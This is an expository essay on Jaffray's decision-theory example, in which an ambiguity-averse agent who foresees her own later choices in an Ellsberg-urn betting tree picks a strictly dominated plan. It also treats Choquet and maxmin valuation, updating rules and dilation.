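# How a sophisticated ambiguity-averse agent can choose a dominated strategy: Jaffray's Ellsberg-urn example

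## Background: bets on an urn of unknown composition, and choices made in stages

An agent is *ambiguity averse* if she prefers bets with known chances to comparable bets with unknown chances. In *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, Jaffray (1998) constructed a short decision problem in which such an agent ends up with a plan that pays less, whatever happens, than another plan in the same problem. She understands the rules, and she avoids the better plan because she correctly predicts her later choices.

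The example uses an urn, a coin, a way to value bets when some of the chances are unknown, and an account of how an agent makes decisions in stages.

### The three-colour urn

The urn comes from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). It holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion that the bettor does not know, so there may be anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls. She bets on the color of one ball drawn at random. She first chooses between winning $100 if the ball is red and winning $100 if it is black. With the urn unchanged, she then chooses between winning $100 if the ball is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow.

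Ellsberg reported that people very often prefer red to black in the first pair and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow in the second. In both pairs, they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know. The chance of red is exactly 1/3, while the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The chance of black or yellow is exactly 2/3, while the chance of red or yellow could be anything from 1/3 to 1.

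No assignment of probabilities fits both choices. Writing p for probability:

- red over black requires p(red) > p(black);
- black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow requires p(black) + p(yellow) > p(red) + p(yellow), and so p(black) > p(red).

Nor does it help to adjust the utility of money, since all four bets have the same two prizes.

The example was directed against Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, in which an agent whose preferences obey a handful of postulates acts as if she assigned a probability to every event and maximised expected utility. One of these postulates, the *sure-thing principle*, requires that if two bets pay the same in some event, the size of that common payoff must not affect which bet the agent prefers. The two pairs of bets on the urn differ only in the common payoff on yellow, which is nothing in the first pair and $100 in the second, yet the preference reverses.

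The evidence in the 1961 paper was informal. Ellsberg questioned colleagues outside any experiment and did not report how many people gave each answer. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the postulates, and a smaller group reversed both of the usual choices, which also violates the sure-thing principle. But a number of people who saw that their preferences conflicted with the postulates decided, after thinking it over, to keep their preferences. Savage, when last asked, was one of them. Their decision matters here because, if ambiguity aversion were a mistake that people corrected on reflection, it would hardly be surprising that it can lead to a bad plan.

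### Valuing a bet without a single probability

A *capacity* is a function that gives every event a weight from 0 to 1. The impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and an event never gets less than a smaller event inside it. A probability meets this description too, but probabilities must also add up: the probability of black or yellow is the sum of the two separate probabilities. Capacities need not add up in this way. For the urn, let the capacity ν take these values:

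- ν(red) = 1/3, and ν(black) = ν(yellow) = 0;
- ν(red or black) = ν(red or yellow) = 1/3, and ν(black or yellow) = 2/3.

Each number is the lowest chance that the event could have, given what the agent knows about the urn.

Schmeidler (1989) found conditions on preferences, weaker than those of standard expected utility, under which an agent acts as if she held a capacity and averaged utilities with the help of an integral due to the mathematician Gustave Choquet. This is *Choquet expected utility*. To apply it, rank the payoffs of a bet from the lowest, c₁, to the highest, cₙ. The agent counts the lowest payoff in full, since she gets at least that much in any case, and weights each step up by the capacity of doing at least that well:

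V = u(c₁) + ν(at least c₂) × [u(c₂) − u(c₁)] + … + ν(at least cₙ) × [u(cₙ) − u(cₙ₋₁)]

If the capacity is additive, V is ordinary expected utility. Let utility equal money, so that u(c) = c. A bet that pays 100 on an event and 0 otherwise then has one step up, from 0 to 100, so its value is 100 times the capacity of the event.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Capacity of winning | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
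| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 33.3 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 | 2/3 | 66.7 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1/3 | 33.3 |

The agent prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefers a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow, as people usually do. Jaffray writes these preferences as two inequalities, ν(red) > ν(black) and ν(red or yellow) < ν(black or yellow). The printed text has "red or black" on the left side of the second inequality, but the payoffs show that this is a misprint.

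The reversal arises because yellow adds different amounts to the capacities of red and black. Adding yellow to red leaves the capacity at 1/3, because all 60 remaining balls might be black. Adding yellow to black raises it from 0 to 2/3, because the two colours together account for all 60 balls whatever the mix. Under an additive probability, yellow would add the same amount in both cases. Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Revealed Likelihood and Knightian Uncertainty*, call the increase in capacity from adding an event its decision weight, and stress that this weight depends on which other events already pay more.

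An agent can make the Ellsberg choices without giving black and yellow zero weight, which is the most cautious weight possible. Barnett and Ding (2024), in *Expected Utility Maximization Under Weakened Assumptions Consistent with Behavioral Economics*, use a less cautious agent who gives black and yellow a capacity of 1/6 each and red-or-yellow a capacity of 1/2. She values the four bets, in the order of the table, at 33.3, 16.7, 66.7 and 50, so she makes the same two choices by smaller margins.

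The values in the table also follow from *maxmin expected utility*. Under this rule, the agent starts from a set of probabilities, one for each possible composition of the urn, and values each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) derived the rule from conditions on preferences in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. The bet on black is worth 0, its expected utility if the urn contains no black balls. The bet on red or yellow is worth 33.3, its expected utility if all 60 balls of unknown color are black. The other two bets are worth 33.3 and 66.7 whatever the composition.

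This agreement holds for every bet on the urn with two payoffs. If a bet pays h on an event E and a smaller sum l otherwise, its expected payoff under a probability p is l + (h − l) × p(E), which is lowest where p(E) is lowest. When the capacity of E is its lowest probability, as it is for the urn, this minimum equals the Choquet value.

With three or more payoffs, the two rules can value a bet differently. Gilboa and Schmeidler cite the condition under which the rules coincide. The capacity must be *convex*, meaning that ν(A or B) + ν(A and B) is always at least ν(A) + ν(B), and the set of probabilities must be its *core*, which contains every probability that gives each event at least its capacity. The urn's capacity meets this condition, though the lowest probabilities over an arbitrary set need not form a convex capacity. The comparisons that decide Jaffray's example are all between bets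 with two payoffs, so the agent may follow either rule.

### Decision trees, strategies and dominance

A *decision tree* represents a problem in which the agent chooses more than once and learns something between choices. She picks the branch at some points of the tree, and chance determines it at others. A *state* is a description of everything she does not control. In a problem about one draw from the urn, the state is the colour of the ball, and in Jaffray's example it is the colour together with the side on which a coin lands. A *strategy*, or plan, specifies what she will do at each decision point she may reach.

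A strategy and a state together determine the path through the tree, and therefore the payoff. A strategy is thus a bet like those in the table, with a payoff for every state, and the agent can value it by the same formula. This assumes what Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, calls reduction, which means that the agent cares about what a plan pays in each state and does not value the order of choices and news for its own sake.

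One of Siniscalchi's examples, with the colours renamed and the prizes scaled up to 100, uses the urn in a two-stage problem. At the start, the agent can take a safe option that pays 50 if the ball is red or black, or she can wait. If she waits, she learns whether the ball is yellow, and if it is not, she bets on red or on black for a prize of 100. If the ball is yellow, she gets 100 whatever she chose. Each of her three strategies has the same value under the maxmin rule as under the Choquet formula.

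| Strategy | Red | Black | Yellow | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the safe option | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Wait, then bet on red | 100 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Wait, then bet on black | 0 | 100 | 100 | 66.7 |

The last two rows are the same as the bets on red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow. At the start, the best plan is to wait and then bet on black, because that plan wins on all 60 black and yellow balls.

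A strategy is *strictly dominated* if some other strategy in the same tree pays more in every state. Jaffray's own definition is a little wider and also covers a strategy if another never pays less and sometimes pays more. None of the three strategies here strictly dominates another. Dominance is a strong reason to reject a plan because it does not depend on beliefs, since the other plan would have paid more whatever the urn contains.

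An ambiguity-averse agent who chose among whole strategies once and for all would never pick a strictly dominated one. If one strategy pays at least some amount d more than another in every state, its lowest expected payoff is higher by at least d, and so is its Choquet value. She can end up with a dominated strategy only if she has to choose again later.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

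Suppose the agent waits and learns that the ball is not yellow. She updates each probability in her set separately by Bayes' rule. If the urn holds k black balls, 30 + k balls remain possible, and the chance of red is 30/(30 + k), which ranges from 1/3 when k is 60 to 1 when k is 0. The chance of black is k/(30 + k), which ranges from 0 to 2/3. Under the maxmin rule, a bet on red is now worth 33.3 and a bet on black is worth 0, so she bets on red, contrary to the plan that looked best at the start.

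A *naive* agent does not consider whether she will keep to her plan. She waits, intending to bet on black, but then bets on red. She thus carries out the strategy worth 33.3 at the start, the lowest value of the three.

A *sophisticated* agent anticipates this. Jaffray observes that at any decision point she can enforce only her next move, since her future selves will choose the later ones. She therefore distinguishes strategies that are merely *feasible*, meaning that every step is open to her, from those that are also *available*, meaning that she would still prefer to follow them when the later choices arrive. Waiting and then betting on black is feasible but not available, so she compares the safe option, worth 50, with waiting and then betting on red, worth 33.3, and takes the safe option.

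The idea of sophisticated choice goes back to Strotz (1955). *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* studies how people spread their consumption over time. It leaves out uncertainty, and the conflict between earlier and later preferences comes from impatience. Unless a person discounts future satisfactions at a constant rate, the plan that looks best today will in general stop looking best later. Strotz advises someone who knows this to find "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". In a finite decision tree, the agent does this by *backward induction*. She works out what she would choose at the last decision points, treats those choices as given, and moves back one step at a time to the start.

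Strotz noted that a person may prefer to bind herself in advance when she can, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast. Doing so changes the problem, because it removes branches from the decision tree.

*Resolute* choice leaves every branch of the decision tree available. The resolute agent waits, learns that the ball is not yellow, and bets on black as planned, although she would now rather bet on red. Jaffray takes the idea from the philosopher Edward McClennen's book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) and extends it to any form of cooperation among the agent's successive selves, not only obedience to the first. In the urn problem, obedience secures the strategy worth 66.7, but Strotz thought it irrational to continue with a plan merely because it had once been the best.

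### Separability, dynamic consistency and the expected-utility benchmark

Two properties conflict in the urn problem. *Separability*, which many authors call consequentialism, holds when the agent's choice at a decision point depends only on what can still happen from there. *Dynamic consistency* holds when the plan she judges best at the start is still the one she judges best at each later point she reaches.

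The ambiguity-averse agent who updates in the way just described is separable but not consistent. Changing the payoff on yellow from 100 to 0 in all three strategies shows how the two properties conflict. At the second stage she still bets on red, because she knows that the ball is not yellow. At the start, however, waiting to bet on red is now worth 33.3, the safe option 16.7 and waiting to bet on black 0, so her first plan agrees with her later choice. Her initial ranking of red and black therefore depends on the payoff on yellow, which a separable agent ignores once she knows that the ball is not yellow. To be consistent in both versions, she would have to bet on red when yellow pays 0 and on black when it pays 100, and so give up separability. An agent who obeyed the sure-thing principle would not face this conflict, because her initial ranking would be the same in both versions.

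An agent who maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule has both properties. Fix her first move, and let A₁, A₂ and so on be the things she might then learn, exactly one of which will turn out true. The expected utility of her whole plan splits into parts:

Σ P(s) u(c(s)) = Σⱼ P(Aⱼ) × [ Σ P(s | Aⱼ) u(c(s)) ]

The sum on the left runs over all states s, where c(s) is the payoff in state s. The sum inside the brackets runs only over the states in which Aⱼ is true. Jaffray points out that each bracket is what the agent maximises once she has learned Aⱼ, and that payoffs outside Aⱼ do not enter into it. This gives separability. The weights P(Aⱼ) do not depend on what she does later, so a better continuation after Aⱼ raises the value of the whole plan without changing the other brackets. A plan that is best overall must therefore continue in the best way after every piece of news that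 has a positive probability, which is dynamic consistency.

Suppose yellow pays 100 again and the agent is sure that the urn holds 40 black balls and 20 yellow ones. If the ball is not yellow, it is black with probability 4/7 and red with probability 3/7, so she will bet on black, for an expected payoff of 57.1. The ball is not yellow with probability 7/9, so the expected payoff of waiting, calculated at the start, is 7/9 × 57.1 + 2/9 × 100 = 66.7, against 61.1 for the safe option. She would make the same choice if she compared all three strategies at once, since waiting to bet on red has an expected payoff of only 55.6. If yellow pays nothing, all three values fall by 22.2 and their order does not change.

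Backward induction therefore gives such an agent a plan with the highest expected utility in the whole tree. That plan cannot be strictly dominated, because a plan that paid more in every state would have a higher expected utility under any probabilities. The sophisticated agent in Jaffray's example also works backward through her tree, but she uses a capacity instead of a probability, and the plan she reaches may be strictly dominated.

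## The decision tree in which looking ahead leads to a worse strategy

Jaffray adds a fair coin toss, which does not affect the draw, to Ellsberg's urn example. Each state combines a side of the coin with a colour, so there are six states. The agent first chooses Up or Down.

If she moves Down, she makes no further choices. She receives a small bonus, e, and holds the *matching bet*, which pays 100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. If she moves Up, she sees how the coin lands and then, still without knowing the ball's colour, chooses between two bets that each pay 100 if she wins. After heads, she can bet on red, or bet on black and receive a bonus of 2e. After tails, she can bet on red, or bet on yellow and receive a bonus of 2e. She keeps any bonus whether she wins or loses.

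### The payoffs in the six states

The matching bet has a known chance of winning, although neither black nor yellow has a known chance. If the urn holds k black balls and 60 − k yellow ones, the chance is

1/2 × k/90 + 1/2 × (60 − k)/90 = 30/90 = 1/3.

Each extra black ball raises the first term by as much as it lowers the second, so k cancels out. The matching bet and the bet on red are therefore each worth 33.3 to the agent before the coin lands.

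She has five strategies. One is to move Down, and the other four are to move Up and then choose one of two bets after heads and one of two after tails. With e = 1, they pay as follows.

| Strategy | Heads, red | Heads, black | Heads, yellow | Tails, red | Tails, black | Tails, yellow | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 1 | 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 101 | 34.3 |
| Up, then red after either toss | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
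| Up, then black after heads and yellow after tails | 2 | 102 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 102 | 35.3 |
| Up, then black after heads and red after tails | 2 | 102 | 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 17.7 |
| Up, then red after heads and yellow after tails | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 102 | 17.7 |

The third strategy, the *matching plan*, reproduces the matching bet through two later choices and adds a bonus of 2. Down gives the same bet with a bonus of 1, so the matching plan pays 1 more than Down in all six columns and strictly dominates it.

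The last two strategies have low values because each bets on only one of the two colours whose proportions are unknown. Someone who bets on black after heads and red after tails does badly if the urn holds no black balls, and has no bet on yellow to make up for it.

Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, calls respect for strict dominance "an undisputed rationality requirement". He does not make the same claim when the two plans pay the same in some states, because the agent might reasonably neglect the states in which they differ. That reasoning cannot excuse choosing Down, which pays less than the other plan in every column.

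### Working backwards

Suppose the agent has moved Up and the coin has landed heads. She has learned nothing about the urn from the toss. The chance of red is still exactly 1/3, so the red bet is worth 33.3. The chance of black could still be anything from 0 to 2/3, so the bet on black with its bonus is worth 2 + 100 × 0 = 2, and she takes the red bet. If the coin has landed tails, she compares the red bet with a bet on yellow, finds the same two values, and takes the red bet again.

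At the start, the sophisticated agent foresees both choices. If she moves Up, she will end with the red bet whichever way the coin lands, and that bet is worth 33.3 to her. Moving Down is worth 1 + 33.3 = 34.3, so she moves Down.

She does so even though she values the matching plan at 35.3, more than anything else in the tree. Jaffray explains that she treats this plan as infeasible in practice because she knows she would abandon it after the toss. Whether she is right to leave it out of the comparison is disputed, but she predicts her own behaviour correctly. Down is in effect the matching plan without the later choices, and she gives up 1 to remove them.

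Unlike the agent who looks ahead, a naive agent does not end up with a dominated strategy in this tree. She moves Up intending to follow the matching plan, but takes the red bet after seeing the coin. At the start she would have valued that strategy at only 33.3, less than Down. But no strategy in the tree dominates it, because it pays 100 when the ball is red, while Down and the matching plan then pay almost nothing.

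An agent who maximises expected utility would never move Down in this tree. For example, suppose she is sure that there are 40 black balls and 20 yellow ones. After heads she bets on black, with an expected payoff of 46.4, and after tails she bets on red, with an expected payoff of 33.3. Moving Up is then worth 39.9 to her, compared with 34.3 for Down.

### How large the sure loss can be

The loss in this example is small, at 1 on prizes of 100, but it could be larger depending on the bonuses and on how averse the agent is to ambiguity.

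Leave e open and write ν(black) for the capacity of black, which is also the capacity of yellow. After heads, the agent takes the red bet if

100 × 1/3 > 2e + 100 × ν(black),

which rearranges to

2e < 100 × (1/3 − ν(black)).

The condition after tails is the same, with yellow in place of black. At the start she must also prefer Down to the red bet, so e + 33.3 must exceed 33.3, which holds for any positive e. Jaffray states the result for a "small enough" bonus e, which by the inequality means less than 16.7 when ν(black) = 0.

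The right-hand side of the inequality is the agent's *ambiguity premium*, the smallest sure sum for which she would accept a bet on black instead of a bet on red. It is 33.3 for the very cautious agent considered so far, because she gives no weight to a bet on black.

The same problem arises for a less ambiguity-averse agent. Suppose she is sure that the urn contains at least 18 black balls and at least 18 yellow ones, so that each colour has a capacity of 0.2. A bet on black is now worth 20 and her ambiguity premium is 13.3. With e = 1, the alternative to the red bet is worth 22 after either toss, still well below 33.3, so she again foresees that she will take red. The value of Down is unchanged, because the matching bet wins with chance 1/3 whatever the urn's composition. She moves Down, and the matching plan would again have paid 1 more in every state. Her upper limit on e falls to 6.7.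 For Barnett and Ding's agent, who gives black and yellow a capacity of 1/6 each, the limit is 8.3. Any capacity below 1/3 allows some positive e, so making the agent less cautious reduces the possible loss but does not eliminate it.

If 2e equals the premium, she is indifferent after the toss. Siniscalchi adds a tie-breaking rule to backward induction for such cases. If she breaks ties in favour of the plan she preferred at the start, she will carry out the matching plan and can safely move Up, so the inequality has to be strict.

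Jaffray's two bonuses are e and 2e, which keeps the loss below half the premium. Nothing in the argument requires that ratio. Let Down carry a bonus of a, and let the bets on black and yellow after Up carry a bonus of b. The agent moves Down if two conditions hold:

- a > 0, so that Down is better than ending with the red bet;
- b < 100 × (1/3 − ν(black)), so that she would take the red bet after the toss.

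The matching plan pays b − a more than Down in every state. Setting a near 0 and b near the premium brings this difference as close to the premium as one likes.

With ν(black) = 0 again, a = 0.1 and b = 33, a bet on black or a bet on yellow is worth 33 after the toss and the red bet is worth 33.3, so she would take red. She therefore values Up at 33.3 and Down at 33.4, and moves Down. Down pays 100.1 if she wins the matching bet and 0.1 if she loses it, while the matching plan pays 133 and 33 in the same states. She gives up 32.9 whatever happens, almost a third of the prize, to gain 0.1 in value over moving Up and then betting on red, the only other plan she expected to follow. For the agent with capacities of 0.2, the same construction produces a sure loss of up to 13.3.

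The loss in this tree is always smaller than the premium, because a bonus that large would make her willing to carry out the matching plan. The premium falls to zero as the capacity of black approaches 1/3, where she is indifferent between betting on black and betting on red.

The coin need not be fair either. If it lands heads with chance q, the lowest chance of winning the matching bet over all compositions is 2/3 times the smaller of q and 1 − q. With e = 10 and a coin that lands heads 40 per cent of the time, that chance is 26.7 per cent, so Down is worth 36.7 to the agent. After the toss she would still prefer the red bet, at 33.3, to the alternative, at 20. She therefore moves Down and forgoes 10 in every state. The bonus on Down has to compensate for the matching bet being somewhat ambiguous when the coin is unfair, but the dominance depends only on the bonuses.

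### Three updating rules with the same result

The calculation assumed that the toss does not change the agent's capacities for the colours. Someone with a single probability can update it by Bayes' rule, but there are several rules for updating capacities, and they can give different results. One might therefore suspect that the dominated choice results from a bad rule.

Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2009), in *Comparing Three Ways to Update Choquet Beliefs*, set out three of them. Let E be the event that the agent has learned to be true, and let A be the event she wants to bet on. The updated capacity of A is:

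- under the *generalised Bayesian* rule, ν(A and E) / [ν(A and E) + 1 − ν(A or not E)];
- under the *Dempster–Shafer* rule, [ν(A or not E) − ν(not E)] / [1 − ν(not E)];
- under the *optimistic* rule, ν(A and E) / ν(E).

All three rules reduce to Bayes' rule when the capacity is additive, but they reflect different attitudes when it is not. Eichberger and colleagues study a family of capacities that mix optimism with pessimism, and find that only the generalised Bayesian rule preserves the mixture. The Dempster–Shafer rule makes the agent a complete pessimist whatever news she receives, and the optimistic rule makes her a complete optimist.

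In Jaffray's tree, E is the event that the coin lands heads, and its chance is exactly 1/2. For red, ν(red and heads) = 1/6 and ν(red or tails) = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. The rules give:

- generalised Bayesian: (1/6) / (1/6 + 1 − 2/3) = 1/3;
- Dempster–Shafer: (2/3 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 1/3;
- optimistic: (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3.

For black, ν(black and heads) = 0 and ν(black or tails) = 1/2, so every rule gives 0. The same holds after tails, with yellow in place of black. The three rules also agree when the capacity of black is not 0. For any colour or combination of colours A, ν(A and heads) = ν(A)/2 and ν(A or tails) = ν(A)/2 + 1/2. With these values, all three formulas give ν(A), so the agent with capacities of 0.2 also keeps them after the toss.

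Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, explain when an agent has a choice among updating rules. If she has no precise probability for the event she learns, she can reasonably update in more than one way, by asking which possibilities the event supports or only which ones it does not contradict. Learning that a fair coin landed heads gives her no such choice, because heads has the same probability under every composition of the urn.

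In Siniscalchi's two-stage problem, by contrast, the agent learns whether the ball is yellow. The probability of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1, depending on the number of black balls, and the rules give different results.

| Rule | Red after heads | Black after heads | Red after "not yellow" | Black after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised Bayesian | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
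| Optimistic | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the Dempster–Shafer rule, the agent's capacities after learning "not yellow" are those of someone who thinks that all 60 balls of uncertain color are black, the composition that made "not yellow" most likely. She then prefers black to red, as she did at the start, and would carry out her original plan. Under the optimistic rule, she acts as if the urn has no black balls and bets on red. Whether she is inconsistent in that problem therefore depends on how she updates, but in Jaffray's tree she cannot avoid inconsistency by switching among these rules.

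Jaffray's use of a Choquet agent raises a technical difficulty with the capacity, not with the updating. The agent needs a capacity for events that combine the coin and the ball. The natural one, used in the calculations above, gives each such event its lowest probability over the possible urns, with the coin fair and independent of the draw. The capacity for the colours alone is convex, but this larger one is not. For example, winning the matching bet has a capacity of 1/3, and so does getting heads and a ball that is not red. Both events occur only when the coin lands heads and the ball is black, which has a capacity of 0, and the event that at least one of them occurs has a capacity of 1/3. Convexity requires the last two capacities to add up to at least 2/3, but they add up to only 1/3.

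Klibanoff (2001), in *Stochastically Independent Randomization and Uncertainty Aversion*, shows that the problem is general. Choquet preferences that are uncertainty averse in Schmeidler's sense (which requires a convex capacity) reduce to expected utility when the problem includes an independent randomising device such as a coin. He concludes that these preferences are unsuitable for such problems, whereas maxmin preferences still allow a wide range of ambiguity aversion. It is therefore safer to model Jaffray's agent with maxmin preferences. If she treats the coin as independent of the draw under every composition of the urn, her values for all five strategies are those in the first table, and she moves Down for the same reason.

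### A version without probabilities or aversion to ambiguity

The following year Jaffray gave an example without an urn or a capacity. The agent knows nothing about how likely the relevant events are and ranks plans by the sum of their highest and lowest possible payoffs. Jaffray considers this rule defensible under complete ignorance. It weights the best and worst cases equally, so the agent is not especially cautious.

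The numbers in this example are illustrative, not Jaffray's own, but they reproduce the pattern he describes. The agent can stop or continue. Stopping pays 3 if an event E holds and 9 if it fails. Continuing pays 10 if E fails. If she continues and E holds, she then chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble that pays 9 or 0.

| Strategy | E fails | E holds, gamble would win | E holds, gamble would lose | Highest plus lowest |
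|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 9 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Continue, then take the sure 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Continue, then gamble | 10 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

At the start, she prefers to continue and then take the sure 4. But if E holds and she applies the rule again, the sure 4 scores 4 + 4 = 8 and the gamble 9 + 0 = 9, so she gambles. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this, compares 12 for stopping with 10 for continuing and gambling, and stops. Continuing and taking the sure 4 would have given her 1 more in every state.

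The reversal comes from the payoff of 10. While E might still fail, 10 is the highest payoff of both plans that continue, so the second choice affects only the lowest payoff, which is 4 with the sure sum and 0 with the gamble. Once E holds, she can no longer get 10, so the gamble raises the highest payoff from 4 to 9, which outweighs the fall in the lowest from 4 to 0. If continuing paid 0 when E failed, the two plans would score 4 and 9 at the start, and her first ranking would agree with her later one. Jaffray changes a payoff in the same way to show the conflict between dynamic consistency and separability.

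*Information Processing under Imprecise Risk with the Hurwicz criterion* (Jaffray and Jeleva, 2007) uses the same rule in a problem where the agent pays to lose an option. The Hurwicz criterion is a weighted average of a plan's lowest and highest expected utilities. With equal weights and complete ignorance, it ranks plans by the sum of their highest and lowest payoffs. If an event E fails, the agent gets 0. If E holds, she chooses between a safer gamble that yields 20 or 10 and a riskier one that yields 25 or 0. At the start, a plan to take the riskier gamble scores 25 + 0 = 25, and a plan to take the safer one scores 20 + 0 = 20. Once E holds, the safer gamble scores 20 + 10 = 30 and the riskier one still scores 25, so she would take the safer one.

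Foreseeing this, she is willing to pay someone to remove the safer gamble in advance. Jaffray and Jeleva put the most she would pay at 5 units, the difference between the two initial scores. In money, the limit is 2.5, because a fee reduces both the highest and lowest payoffs and so lowers the score by twice its size. If she pays a fee of 2, she ends up with 23 or −2, for a score of 21, which she prefers to the 20 she expects if she pays nothing. Yet she could have kept the 2 and taken the riskier gamble anyway, which would have left her 2 better off in every state.

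## Why seeing the coin changes what the agent prefers

Before the toss, the matching bet has a known chance of winning because the uncertainties in its two parts, a bet on black and a bet on yellow, offset each other. After the toss, the agent has only one of these bets, so the chance of winning is unknown.

| Black balls in the urn | Chance of winning before the toss | Chance after heads | Chance after tails |
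|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 15 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 45 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

In every row, the chance before the toss is the average of the two chances after it. But an ambiguity-averse agent looks for the lowest number in a column. That number is 1/3 before the toss, 0 after heads (if the urn has no black balls) and 0 after tails (if it has no yellow ones). No single urn is that bad for her in both cases. Writing Pₖ for the probabilities when there are k black balls:

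- the lowest average is minₖ [½ Pₖ(win | heads) + ½ Pₖ(win | tails)] = 1/3;
- the average of the lowest chances is ½ minₖ Pₖ(win | heads) + ½ minₖ Pₖ(win | tails) = 0.

The lowest average is never smaller than the average of the lowest values, and it is larger whenever no single urn is worst in both cases. With a prize of 100, the difference here is 33.3, which is also the agent's ambiguity premium and the upper limit on her sure loss.

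The toss does not make her more pessimistic about the urn. What changes is that winning now depends on one colour alone.

Seeing the coin also does no harm if she has no choice left. If she moves Down and watches the toss, she will value her bet at 1 instead of 34.3, but watching doesn't change what the bet pays. She accepts the loss from moving Down only because she expects to act on her new valuation if she moves Up.

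The wider range of chances changes her choice only because she is averse to ambiguity. An agent who judged each bet by the midpoint between its lowest and highest chance of winning would value black after heads at 2 + 100 × 1/3 = 35.3, more than the 33.3 for red. That agent would carry out the matching plan, even though her beliefs had become just as imprecise as those of the ambiguity-averse agent.

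### Dilation

Statisticians and philosophers call this widening *dilation*. Suppose the agent's beliefs form a set of probabilities, and she is about to learn which one of A₁, A₂ and so on is true. The observation dilates an event E if, for every Aⱼ,

min P(E | Aⱼ) < min P(E) ≤ max P(E) < max P(E | Aⱼ).

In Jaffray's tree, E is the event that the matching bet wins, and the four numbers are 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3 whichever side the coin lands on. Dilation requires the condition to hold for every Aⱼ. Learning whether the ball is yellow, as in Siniscalchi's two-stage problem, therefore does not dilate the chance of red, because that chance is exactly 0 if the ball is yellow.

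Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation* (2014), trace the earliest discussion of dilation to a dispute over a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good. Good showed that, under certain assumptions, an agent who maximises expected utility can expect to gain from using free information. Dilation raises the question of whether an agent should pay someone not to tell her the result of an experiment. Jaffray's agent similarly gives up 1 to avoid having to choose after seeing the coin.

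Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman made the first systematic study of dilation in 1993. Their conditions concern the correlation between E and what the agent learns, which Pedersen and Wheeler measure by the ratio

S(E, A) = P(E and A) / [P(E) × P(A)].

The ratio S(E, A) is 1 if E and A are independent, above 1 if they are positively correlated and below 1 if negatively correlated. Learning A multiplies the probability of E by this ratio, since P(E | A) = S(E, A) × P(E).

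- A necessary condition for dilation is that, for every Aⱼ, the probabilities that make E least likely after Aⱼ have a ratio below 1, and those that make it most likely have a ratio above 1.
- A sufficient condition is that, for every Aⱼ, some probability that gives E its lowest initial chance has a ratio below 1, and some probability that gives E its highest initial chance has a ratio above 1.

The necessary condition holds because an updated chance of E that is below every initial chance of E must also be below the initial chance given by the same probability. The sufficient condition holds because a ratio below 1 lowers the lowest initial chance, and a ratio above 1 raises the highest.

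For the matching bet, the ratio is k/30 after heads and 2 − k/30 after tails. Winning is independent of the coin only if the urn holds exactly 30 black balls. Heads lowers the agent's chance of winning if there are fewer and raises it if there are more, and she does not know which is the case. The initial chance of winning is 1/3 for every possible urn, so the urns with 0 and 60 black balls are enough to meet the sufficient condition.

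Pedersen and Wheeler stress that dilation is impossible if the agent knows E to be independent of everything she might learn. They argue that the most striking examples in the literature equivocate about independence. In Jaffray's tree, the colour of the ball is independent of the coin under every composition of the urn, so the range for black stays at 0 to 2/3 after she sees the coin. Only the chance of winning the bet dilates, and winning depends on both the colour and the coin.

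### White's coin and the case against dilation

Some philosophers regard dilation as a reason to reject imprecise beliefs. Their best-known example is a puzzle that Roger White published in 2009. Topey retells it in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* (2012). Mark has no idea whether some proposition p is true, but Jack knows. Jack paints over the faces of a fair coin, then writes whichever of "p" and "not p" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "p" facing up.

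Mark now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if p is true, so he must be equally confident in both. Before the toss, his confidence in heads was 1/2, and his confidence in p ranged from 0 to 1. If he updates each probability in his set by Bayes' rule, his confidence in heads spreads to the same range. The same would have happened if "not p" had come up.

White's formal argument against this uses Bas van Fraassen's *Reflection Principle*. Because Mark knows that he will respond rationally to what he learns, the principle requires him to adopt now any degree of confidence that he is sure he will have later. Mark can foresee that his confidence in heads will range from 0 to 1 whichever side comes up, so it should already range from 0 to 1, even though he knows the coin is fair. White finds this absurd and concludes that Mark's confidence in p must have been precise from the start.

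Jaffray's tree has much the same structure as White's example, with winning the matching bet in place of heads. The chance of winning is known before the toss. After the toss, the agent learns which color wins, black after heads and yellow after tails, but the chance of drawing that color is unknown.

James Joyce replied to White in 2010 that Mark's two possible later states differ. They are "complementary", in that the probabilities that make heads likely if "p" comes up make it unlikely if "not p" comes up. Mark therefore has no single later belief to adopt in advance.

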